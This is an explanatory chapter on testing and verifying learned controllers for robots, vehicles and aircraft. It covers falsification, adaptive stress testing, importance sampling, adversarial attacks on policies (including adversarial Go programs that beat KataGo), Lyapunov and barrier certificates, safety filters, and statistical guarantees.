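Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. In falsification, a program instead searches a simulator for disturbances that make the controller fail. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe it as an optimisation problem. The tester writes down a safety rule and a margin that measures how far a run is from breaking it. The program then repeats these steps:

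1. Choose a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts or another vehicle's movements, and run the simulation.
2. Calculate the safety margin for that run.
3. Use the results so far to choose disturbances that should make the margin smaller.
4. Stop when the margin falls below zero, which means a failure, or when the time runs out.

For example, one rule for aircraft is that two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. If h and v are the two distances, the margin is

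min over time of [ max( h − 500, v − 100 ) ]

A run in which the planes' closest approach is 800 feet horizontally and 60 feet vertically has a margin of 300, so it is safe. The program can use the margin to detect that it is getting closer to a failure, which it could not do with only a record of success or failure. But the larger quantity can dominate the margin. In this run, a small change in vertical distance has no effect on the margin, so the tester may need to rescale the distances.

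The search program can test a large neural network because it doesn't require knowledge of how the controller works. An unsuccessful search doesn't rule out failures, whereas a proof can rule them out for every disturbance in a set.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may find an extremely unlikely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane too late for any controller to avoid the collision. They therefore search for the most likely path to a failure.

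One method treats the search for failures as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner chooses the disturbances. The learner's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Because these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, the learner maximises its total reward by finding the most likely failure.

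In the simple example of the tilting pole with feedback, the tilt follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), where the random pushes w have a standard deviation of 0.1. The pole starts upright, and a tilt of 0.5 counts as a failure. A single push of 0.5 would cause a failure, and so would four successive pushes of 0.05, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.38. The four-push sequence is about 19 times as likely because large pushes are so rare. The most likely failure therefore comes from several pushes in the same direction, each stronger than the last.

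Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, in simulated encounters between two or three planes. A variant of the method searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. This can reveal situations that a new controller handles worse than its predecessor, even if it is safer on average.

The reward can also discourage the learner from finding failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that the learner may learn to choose only ordinary disturbances because they earn more at every step. Testers can add a hint, such as a reward for bringing a car closer to a pedestrian, but a good hint is not always available. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used go-explore, an algorithm that returns to promising situations it has already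 reached and explores from there. Without a hint, it found collisions at a simulated pedestrian crossing in cases that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

### Importance sampling

Neither kind of search estimates how often a controller fails in ordinary use. Importance sampling does this by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and then correcting for the change. If x is a set of conditions, p(x) its probability in use and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from N runs is

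failure rate ≈ (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose a drone meets a strong gust in 1 flight out of 1,000. A tester runs 1,000 simulated flights and includes a gust in half of them. The drone crashes in 100 of the 500 gusty flights and in none of the calm ones. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 flights. Ordinary random testing would need about 550,000 flights for the same precision.

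If the drone had also crashed in one calm flight, that crash would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. It would raise the estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0022, so a single result would account for most of it. A method that makes the wrong conditions common can therefore give very unstable estimates. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of p(x). If gusts actually occur in 1 flight out of 100, the true crash rate is ten times the original estimate of 0.0002. A condition that never appears in the test contributes nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

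Long drives make the weights harder to control, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated surrounding cars to behave normally most of the time and make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. The training used only these moments, since the rest contained little information about crashes. They then tested a real automated car on a physical track, where it reacted to the simulated traffic as if it were there. They estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The estimates still depend on how accurately the model of normal traffic represents human drivers.

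### Searching for failures in VLAs

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, searched for scenes in which VLAs fail to pick up an object. One version of their method begins with varied scenes until it has at least one success and one failure. It then trains a small model to predict, from the object's type, position and orientation, whether the robot will fail. The method gives each new candidate scene a score:

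score = α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from scenes already tested

The search runs the scene with the highest score, adds the result to the data and retrains the small model. The number α rises from near 0 to 0.85 during the test, so the search explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures. With α = 0.5, for example, a scene with a 60 per cent predicted chance of failure and a distance of 0.6 scores 0.6. A scene with a 90 per cent chance but a distance of only 0.1 scores 0.5, because it would probably repeat a known failure.

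One of the four models tested, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in 64.4 per cent of scenes under a baseline method but only 34.7 per cent under the new search. The lower figure does not estimate the robot's success rate in use, because the search chose difficult scenes and did not reweight the results to correct for this. Similarly, in a search in *VLAMotor*, 1,108 of 1,200 generated test cases made VLAs fail. Such a figure shows how effective the search is only if the same models usually succeed in randomly chosen scenes.

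### Small changes to observations

An attacker who can alter a policy's observations may not need a difficult scene to make the policy fail. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that changing game images too slightly for a person to notice could sharply reduce the scores of trained Atari policies.

Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a policy fail because many tiny effects can add up. Suppose a policy turns left or right according to a weighted sum of an image's 7,056 pixels, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, the sum rises by 7,056 × 0.0001, or about 0.71. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only 0.008. Real policies are not weighted sums, but an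 attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output and do much the same thing. A policy that passes a test with random noise may therefore fail under much smaller deliberate changes.

Random noise can also severely reduce a controller's performance. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for a simulated running robot trained without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the robot's return by 84 per cent when added to its observations and by 34 per cent when added to its actions. Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations do not mean equally strong disturbances.

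### Opponents in the game of Go

An adversary can also attack a policy through ordinary moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. For example, KataGo would fail to defend a large ring-shaped group of its stones that was about to be captured. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

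KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, but the weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions like those in the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring-shaped trap.

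KataGo had played a huge number of games against itself, so a lack of experience is an unlikely explanation. Its training games seldom led to these positions, but an attacker could reach them in almost every game. The results also show that testing a defence only against the attack that inspired it is not enough. A better test is to train a new attacker against the finished defence, although a stronger attacker might still succeed where that one fails.

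### How much do unlikely failures matter?

Testers disagree about how much weight to give the worst failure they can find. Lee and colleagues' example of a swerving car illustrates the argument for ignoring some failures. If a collision almost never happens and no controller could prevent it, engineers who try to prevent it may make the car too cautious in ordinary traffic.

A failure that is rare for one vehicle can be common for a fleet. A failure with a one-in-ten-million chance per mile would happen about 27 times in 271 million miles. Estimates of small probabilities are also unreliable when several events share a cause. If each traffic light is dark one day in 1,000, and the lights fail independently, three particular lights will be dark on the same day about once in a billion days. But a single power cut can switch them all off at once, as happened in San Francisco. When an opponent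 chooses the conditions, as in Go, they can cause a failure repeatedly even if those conditions are rare in ordinary use.

An average success rate can also hide a failure that is common for some users. Suppose a robot always picks up six kinds of object and never picks up a seventh. If all seven are equally common in the test, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time, but it is useless to someone who needs it only for the seventh. Kanwal and colleagues argue that VLA failures often cluster in this way, so a random test can miss them or underestimate the risk. A search can find the cluster, and importance sampling can then estimate how often those failures occur.

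In their framework, Wibowo and colleagues limit claims of robustness to the conditions that researchers tested. They ask researchers to specify which part of the control loop changed (the starting state, the observations, the way the policy runs on its hardware, the dynamics or the reward) and whether it changed between training and use, during operation, or both. These details matter because the best method for one change can be poor for another. The next table shows the share of their success that two methods for training a simulated robot hand lost under strong changes to the hand's surroundings.

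| Method | New colours | New camera view |
|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 30% | 81% |
| SGQN | 64% | 43% |

An average over the two changes would make the methods look about equally robust, but the better choice depends on whether the colours or the camera will change. None of the studies Wibowo and colleagues reviewed tested a change in how a policy runs on its hardware. For example, compressing a network to fit a cheaper chip can alter the robot's actions even if its surroundings stay the same.

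## Mathematical guarantees for learned controllers

A proof can rule out failures that a search might miss, because it covers every starting state and disturbance in a stated range. But the engineer must supply equations for how the system moves, and many methods also require a policy small enough to analyse.

### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachable sets

A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom because friction steadily reduces its energy. A Lyapunov function V plays the role of energy for a controlled system. It gives each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, use two conditions:

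α₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂‖x‖²

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − α₃)·V(x(t))

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the target, α₁ and α₂ are positive constants, and α₃ is between 0 and 1. Applying the second condition t times shows that V shrinks by a factor of at least (1 − α₃)ᵗ. The first condition turns this into a limit on the distance:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(α₂/α₁) · (1 − α₃)^(t/2) · ‖x(0)‖

With the correction u = −0.6x, the tilting pole follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) when nothing pushes it. The function V = x² then falls by 75 per cent per step, so α₃ is 0.75 and the formula correctly gives a tilt that halves at each step.

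A real motor has a maximum force, which limits where such a proof holds. Suppose u must stay between −1 and 1. A tilt of 9 becomes 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 and the pole recovers, but a tilt of 11 becomes 12.1 − 1 = 11.1 and the pole falls. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system returns to its target, here every tilt below 10.

A barrier function h proves only that the system stays safe. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the controller must satisfy

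h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x(t)), with α between 0 and 1

If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. The system may approach the boundary, but each step uses up at most a fixed fraction of the remaining margin. A robot can meet this condition without ever moving, so the condition does not prove that the robot reaches its target, as a Lyapunov function would.

Engineers can also calculate every state the system could be in. If f gives the next state and W contains the possible disturbances, the reachable sets are

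X(t+1) = all values of f(x, π(x), w) with x in X(t) and w in W

The controller is safe if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. For the pole, suppose each push is at most 0.1 in either direction and the tilt starts at 0. The largest possible tilt then follows r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + 0.1, which gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on. It never exceeds 0.2, whatever the sequence of pushes.

For a neural network, computing the exact set of reachable states usually takes too long, so the software computes a larger set that contains it. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, the proof is valid. If it touches them, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come only from the overestimate.

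Overestimates can grow quickly. Suppose the software calculates the ranges of 1.1x and the correction −0.6x separately, then adds them. This ignores that the correction always opposes the tilt, so the calculated limit follows r(t+1) = 1.7r(t) + 0.1. After ten steps, it is about 28.7, although the true limit is below 0.2. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this problem with a verifier called CLIPPER, which analyses the network and the system's dynamics together.

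### Training a network together with its certificate

Guessing a Lyapunov function is easy for the pole but rarely possible for a robot with many joints. A second neural network can learn one while the policy trains:

1. Sample states and train both networks, with a penalty wherever V does not fall by enough.
2. Have a verifier check the conditions over the whole region of interest.
3. If the verifier finds a state that breaks them, add it to the training data and return to the first step.
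4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, V is a certificate.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm learns V from recorded runs and favours actions that reduce it, but they acknowledge that training a network this way gives no formal guarantee. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the conditions must hold over an entire continuous region, whereas most machine-learning models need only high accuracy on a finite test set. Even if V falls in 99.9 per cent of states, the system could still enter the remaining 0.1 per cent and stay there.

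A suitable network design can reduce the number of conditions a verifier has to check. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), the design makes the Lyapunov function V positive away from the target whatever the network's weights are, so the verifier can skip that condition. The method can also enlarge the certified region afterwards without retraining, though applying it to systems with more dimensions remains future work.

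The verifier uses a method called branch and bound. It first bounds the output of each neuron. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, y), where y is its input. If y can be anywhere from −1 to 3, the output lies between 0 and 0.75(y + 1). The verifier passes such bounds from layer to layer. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into two cases: y ≥ 0, where the output is exactly y, and y < 0, where the output is exactly 0. It keeps splitting, on other neurons or into smaller ranges of states, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

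In the worst case, each neuron doubles the number of cases, so 192 neurons could require 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Good bounds avoid the need to split most neurons, but simple interval bounds often become too loose to be useful over large regions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions.

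### The largest verified systems

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for verification software. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four programs performed on 12 benchmark systems in the category for neural-network controllers. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | State variables | Result |
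|---|---|---|
| Drone settles at a set altitude | 12 | Proved by two programs, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | Proved by two programs, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, set-based training | 4 | Proved by all four programs, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | Proved by one program, for a smaller range of starting states |
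| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | Not proved for the full range of starting states |

The drone's network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and roughly 9,000 parameters. A large VLA has billions of parameters and takes camera images as input. The proof also covers only five seconds of flight. The slower program, CROWN-Reach, had to divide the range of starting states into 1,024 boxes and check each one. A third program, JuliaReach, could prove the result only for a range 100 times narrower in each dimension.

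Small systems can also be hard to verify. The spacecraft has only four state variables and appears safe in simulation, but there is no proof that it is. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target. In the cart task, the controller acts 50 times a second, and they suggest that each additional step makes the overestimate worse.

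Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on a version of the previous year's tasks in which time advances in steps. It solved 10 of 12, more than any program they compared it with. No program solved the drone or spacecraft task in this version. Akinwande and colleagues caution that success in continuous time does not automatically carry over to stepped time, because the stepped system behaves differently.

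### Training a policy that is easier to verify

The set-based training in the table comes from Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Adversarial training usually shows a policy one bad observation at a time. Their method instead trains on every observation within a distance ε of the true state:

1. Surround the current state with the set of all such observations.
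2. Pass the whole set through the policy to obtain a set that contains every action it might take.
3. Adjust the policy to earn more reward with the action at the centre of the set, and to make the set narrower.

The resulting policies could be verified under perturbations up to nine times larger than other training methods allowed. Adversarially trained policies resisted the attacks used in their training, but their guaranteed worst-case return was no better than that of ordinary policies.

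Narrowing the set of actions makes a policy react less to its readings, which can make it cautious. One version produced the most robust drone policy, but the drone climbed more slowly and performed worse than it did under an ordinary policy when perturbations were small. Another version avoided some of this caution but took three to five times as long to train as the ordinary methods. Wendl and colleagues note that engineers must still verify each policy after training, and that existing software cannot handle the more complex simulated robots common in reinforcement-learning research.

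### Supermartingale certificates

The earlier limit of 0.2 on the pole's tilt assumed that no push exceeds 0.1. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so a large enough push is always possible. A guarantee must then be a probability. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. To use one as a safety certificate, the engineer looks for a function V with four properties:

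- V(x) is never negative.
- V(x) is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) is at least β in every unsafe state.
- E[ V(x(t+1)) | x(t) ] ≤ V(x(t)) in every state that is not unsafe.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/β. If each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of V after any number of steps is still at most 1, because V does not rise on average. Let p be the probability that a run has become unsafe by then. Those runs contribute at least p·β to the expected value, and the others contribute at least zero, so p·β ≤ 1 and p ≤ 1/β. The same argument limited false positives in the test that stops comparing two policies once a running number reaches 20.

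Suppose a robot starts three paces from a staircase. Each pace takes it away from the edge with probability 0.9 and towards it with probability 0.1. Let V = 9^(3 − d), where d is the number of paces to the edge. A pace away divides V by 9 and a pace back multiplies it by 9, so the expected next value is

0.9 × V/9 + 0.1 × 9V = V

V is 1 at the start and 729 at the edge, so the robot's chance of ever falling is at most 1 in 729.

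Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained neural networks to act as such certificates. Their verifier checks that the expected value of V falls by a margin at each point on a grid of states. It also calculates how quickly the networks and the system can change between grid points, so a large enough margin proves that the expected value falls between them too. The computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. With 100 points along each axis, a grid has 10,000 points for two state variables and 10²⁴ for twelve.

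Their later work also requires the expected value of V to fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its goal. V cannot become negative, so it cannot keep falling forever. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar certificate for systems that change continuously, and trains it together with the policy. With β = 100, the system reaches its goal without first becoming unsafe with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

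### Small risks over many steps

The robot near the stairs becomes safer as it moves away. A system that faces the same noise at every step does not. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step, independently, its chance of failing at least once in a million steps is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

At 50 steps a second, a million steps take less than six hours. Keeping the total risk over that time to 1 per cent would require a risk of about one in 100 million per step.

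A certificate for such a system usually covers a limited time. If V rises by at most c per step on average, the chance of failure within T steps is at most (V(x(0)) + cT)/β. How tight this bound is depends heavily on V. For example, suppose the pole with feedback starts upright, receives Gaussian pushes of standard deviation 0.1, and fails at a tilt of 0.5. Over ten steps, V = x² gives a bound of 40 per cent, while V = e^(32.5x²) gives 0.26 per cent. The true probability is below 0.02 per cent. Both bounds are correct, but only the second would be much use to an engineer, which is one reason to use a neural network to search for a good V.

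### Why some claims of certain safety fail

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) appeared to offer a stronger guarantee than a small probability of failure. According to its theorem, a system that changes continuously under random noise stays safe forever with probability 1 if the controller keeps the average rate of change of h at or above −h.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves the theorem that these functions guarantee safety with probability one. Its counterexample is a particle that moves purely at random and is safe while its position x is zero or above, so the barrier function is h = x. The particle's average rate of change is zero, which is never less than −x while the particle is safe, so it meets the theorem's condition. But a particle that starts at 1 has a 32 per cent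 chance of crossing zero within one unit of time and a 92 per cent chance within 100. The condition restricts only the average movement, so a random fluctuation can still carry the particle over the boundary.

The original proof divided time into intervals, starting a new one whenever h crossed a chosen level. Once a randomly moving particle reaches such a level, it crosses it infinitely often within any length of time, however short, so the intervals never extend past the moment it reaches the level. Five later papers listed by So and colleagues had used the incorrect guarantee.

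They also proved a corrected version, which requires the controller to push the system back from the boundary with an average strength of about s²/h when the system is close to it, where s is the strength of the noise and h is the distance to the boundary. With s = 1, the required push is 100 at a distance of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the distance shrinks. A push that grows only like 1/√h is not enough, even though it also grows without limit.

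No real motor can supply unlimited force, so a physical robot cannot achieve this guarantee under such noise. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the control inputs must be unbounded at the safety boundary. A more realistic goal is to calculate the probability of staying safe, and Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) propose a barrier function for this in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*.

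### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action during use, so it requires no proof about the network that proposed the action. The filter can therefore protect a policy far too large to verify, provided it has a good enough model of the robot and its surroundings.

A shield filters a controller's actions in a system with a finite number of states. Before the controller runs, a program starts with the set of all states that are not already unsafe. It repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set, until no such state remains. While the controller runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside the remaining set.

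For example, suppose a robot approaches the edge of a staircase on a floor divided into squares. At each step it can change its speed by one square per step, and then it moves. To stop from a speed of 3, it needs 2 + 1 = 3 more squares. If it has only two squares left at that speed, it has not yet fallen but can no longer avoid falling, so the program removes this state. If the policy selects a speed of 3 again with five squares left, the robot would reach the removed state, so the shield makes it slow to 2.

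A barrier-function filter works with continuous movements. At each moment, it takes the policy's proposed action and finds the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. For example, if h is a robot's distance from a wall, the condition could be dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α = 1 per second. The robot could then approach the wall at no more than 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, and no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away.

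The filter slows the robot down. A robot driving at 1 metre per second would take 1.9 seconds to go from 2 metres to 10 centimetres from the wall, but with the filter it takes 3.3 seconds. Setting α to 5 would remove almost all of the delay, but the robot would have to brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. If its brakes are weaker than that, the guarantee fails.

A predictive safety filter can allow faster movement because it plans an escape. At each step, it does the following:

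1. It predicts where the policy's proposed action would take the robot.
2. From there, it searches for a short plan that ends in a known safe condition, such as a standstill, and avoids danger on the way despite any disturbance in the model.
3. If it finds a plan, it lets the robot carry out the proposed action and stores the plan.
4. If it does not, it looks for the closest action that does have such a plan. If it finds none in time, it carries out the next step of the stored plan.

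A robot that starts with a valid plan will always have one if the model is correct. An unstable robot's plan usually needs to include feedback. The safety check also has to be fast, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) represents possible positions as zonotopes, which are shapes that a computer can easily add together and test for collisions.

Researchers have tried such filters on hardware. In *A Predictive Safety Filter for Learning-Based Racing Control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) used one to keep a miniature car on its track while a person or an imitation-learning policy drove aggressively. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used reachable sets to keep a drone from crashing while it learned a suitable flight policy by reinforcement learning.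 These demonstrations show that filters can run fast enough for real vehicles but are too small to establish a failure rate.

### Guarantees from sampled environments

Verification and safety filters need a model of the system. Statistical guarantees instead need a sample of the conditions the robot will meet. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, trained policies that come with a limit on their average cost in new environments. Their policy is random: at the start of each episode, the robot draws its network from a distribution P. The designer chooses a starting distribution P₀ before seeing the training environments, and training turns it into P. If the cost of an episode is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

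average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

N is the number of training environments, and KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution. Suppose a robot fails in 5 per cent of episodes across 1,000 training environments, the divergence is 10, and δ = 0.01. The last term is then 9.7 percentage points, so the robot should fail in at most 14.7 per cent of episodes in new environments. With only 100 training environments, the term would be about 30 percentage points.

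The formula also penalises memorisation. A policy that does well in training but badly elsewhere must usually have a large divergence, because otherwise the bound would be false. But for a large network, the divergence can be so high that the bound is useless even if the policy generalises well. With 1,000 environments and a divergence of 2,000, the last term exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any failure rate.

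Majumdar and colleagues trained policies to minimise this bound, and tested the approach in simulation and on a small drone that flew around obstacles. An engineer could instead set aside some environments for testing and calculate a confidence limit from the results. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using the same environments for both training and the guarantee.

Conformal prediction adds an error margin to the predictions of any model. Suppose a robot predicts where nearby people will be in one second. An engineer records its error at 99 randomly chosen moments and uses the 95th smallest as the margin. If conditions stay the same, the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within the margin. For n recorded errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is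 (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

This argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Distribution shift violates this assumption. If the engineer recorded the errors in a quiet office and the robot works in a crowded station, the margin's guarantee no longer holds. The robot can cause the shift itself, because people may move differently around a robot that keeps its distance.

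The 95 per cent is also an average. If one crossing in five happens at rush hour, the margin could hold every time in quiet conditions but only 75 per cent of the time at rush hour. With a 5 per cent chance of a miss at each moment, the chance of at least one miss also grows over an episode. Engineers can avoid this by recording the largest error in each episode, which gives a wider margin whose 95 per cent guarantee covers the whole of the next episode.

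### A layered guarantee for imitation learning

A cloned policy can fail because it copies the demonstrator imperfectly or because the real system differs from the model. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, use a separate layer for each problem. They measure the average distance between the real robot's state and the state that the demonstrator would have reached in the model, and show that

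total gap ≤ gap from imperfect copying + gap from disturbances and model errors

The upper layer trains the policy to match both the demonstrator's actions and how those actions change with the state. For example, the earlier rule u = 0.7x matched a demonstrator who did nothing at x = 0, but it made small errors grow. If the demonstrator would also have done nothing at slightly different values of x, the correct slope is 0, and this training would penalise a slope of 0.7. The upper bound on the copying gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

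The lower layer predicts the robot's next state and compares it with the measured one. It uses the difference to estimate the disturbance, smooths the estimate and adds a correction to the policy's action. This layer needs no training, so its part of the bound does not improve with more demonstrations.

The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. Under the demonstrator's control, any two runs of the model must move closer together over time, which rules out many tasks with collisions or contact. The engineer must also know in advance how quickly the disturbances can grow with the state. One of the theorems requires the learned policy to keep the model's state within limits. Gahlawat and colleagues do not provide a training method that ensures this, and leave it to future work.

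They tested the design in one simulated system with four state variables, using 20 demonstrations. Over 100 runs with disturbances and model errors, the copied policy became unstable when used alone, but the two layers together kept the gap bounded. This is a useful check of the theory, but the system is much simpler than a robot that uses cameras.

### A proof about a model

Critics object that a proof covers a set of equations and not the real system. The ARCH-COMP results show that changing an assumption in those equations can change the outcome. Three programs assumed that a network updates its command 20 times a second, and proved that it swings a pendulum into the required range in time. A fourth program assumed continuous updates and found a run in which the same network was too slow.

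Another task involves software that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid an approaching aircraft. For one starting condition, three verification programs proved that the planes stay apart if the pilot responds with an acceleration in the middle of the permitted range. With the worst permitted acceleration, two of those programs found a near collision. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on how pilots respond.

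Defenders of formal methods reply that every engineer relies on assumptions, and that a proof makes them explicit. Engineers can then test them. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may fail if the model does not match the real system. They point to reachset conformance methods, which search for a model whose reachable sets contain all measurements from the real system. This catches model errors that appear in the measurements, but a new disturbance can still push the system outside the sets.

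A robot can also check some assumptions while it works. The proof that the pole never tilts beyond 0.2 assumes pushes of at most 0.1. The controller can calculate each push afterwards as w(t) = x(t+1) − 0.5x(t), and switch to a more cautious mode if one exceeds 0.1. Similarly, when Fisac and colleagues introduced a strong disturbance during a drone flight, the drone's confidence in its model fell and it safely retreated.

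Such a monitor detects a violation only after it has begun. If the pole's limited motor can recover only from tilts of up to 10, and a single push of 12 tips the pole further than that, detection comes too late to help. The cautious mode also needs its own guarantee that covers the state the robot is in when the original assumption fails. Monitoring therefore works best for conditions that worsen gradually and that sensors can measure directly, such as wind or motor temperature.

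Monitoring whether a camera system has interpreted a scene correctly is much harder. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the environment as a current challenge in verifying reinforcement learning, along with the limited range of properties that engineers can specify for neural networks. An engineer might prove that a car never enters a lane marked as closed on its internal map, but the proof would not help if the car's software failed to recognise a construction zone, as Waymo's may have done in May 2026. A monitor that uses the same cameras could miss it too.
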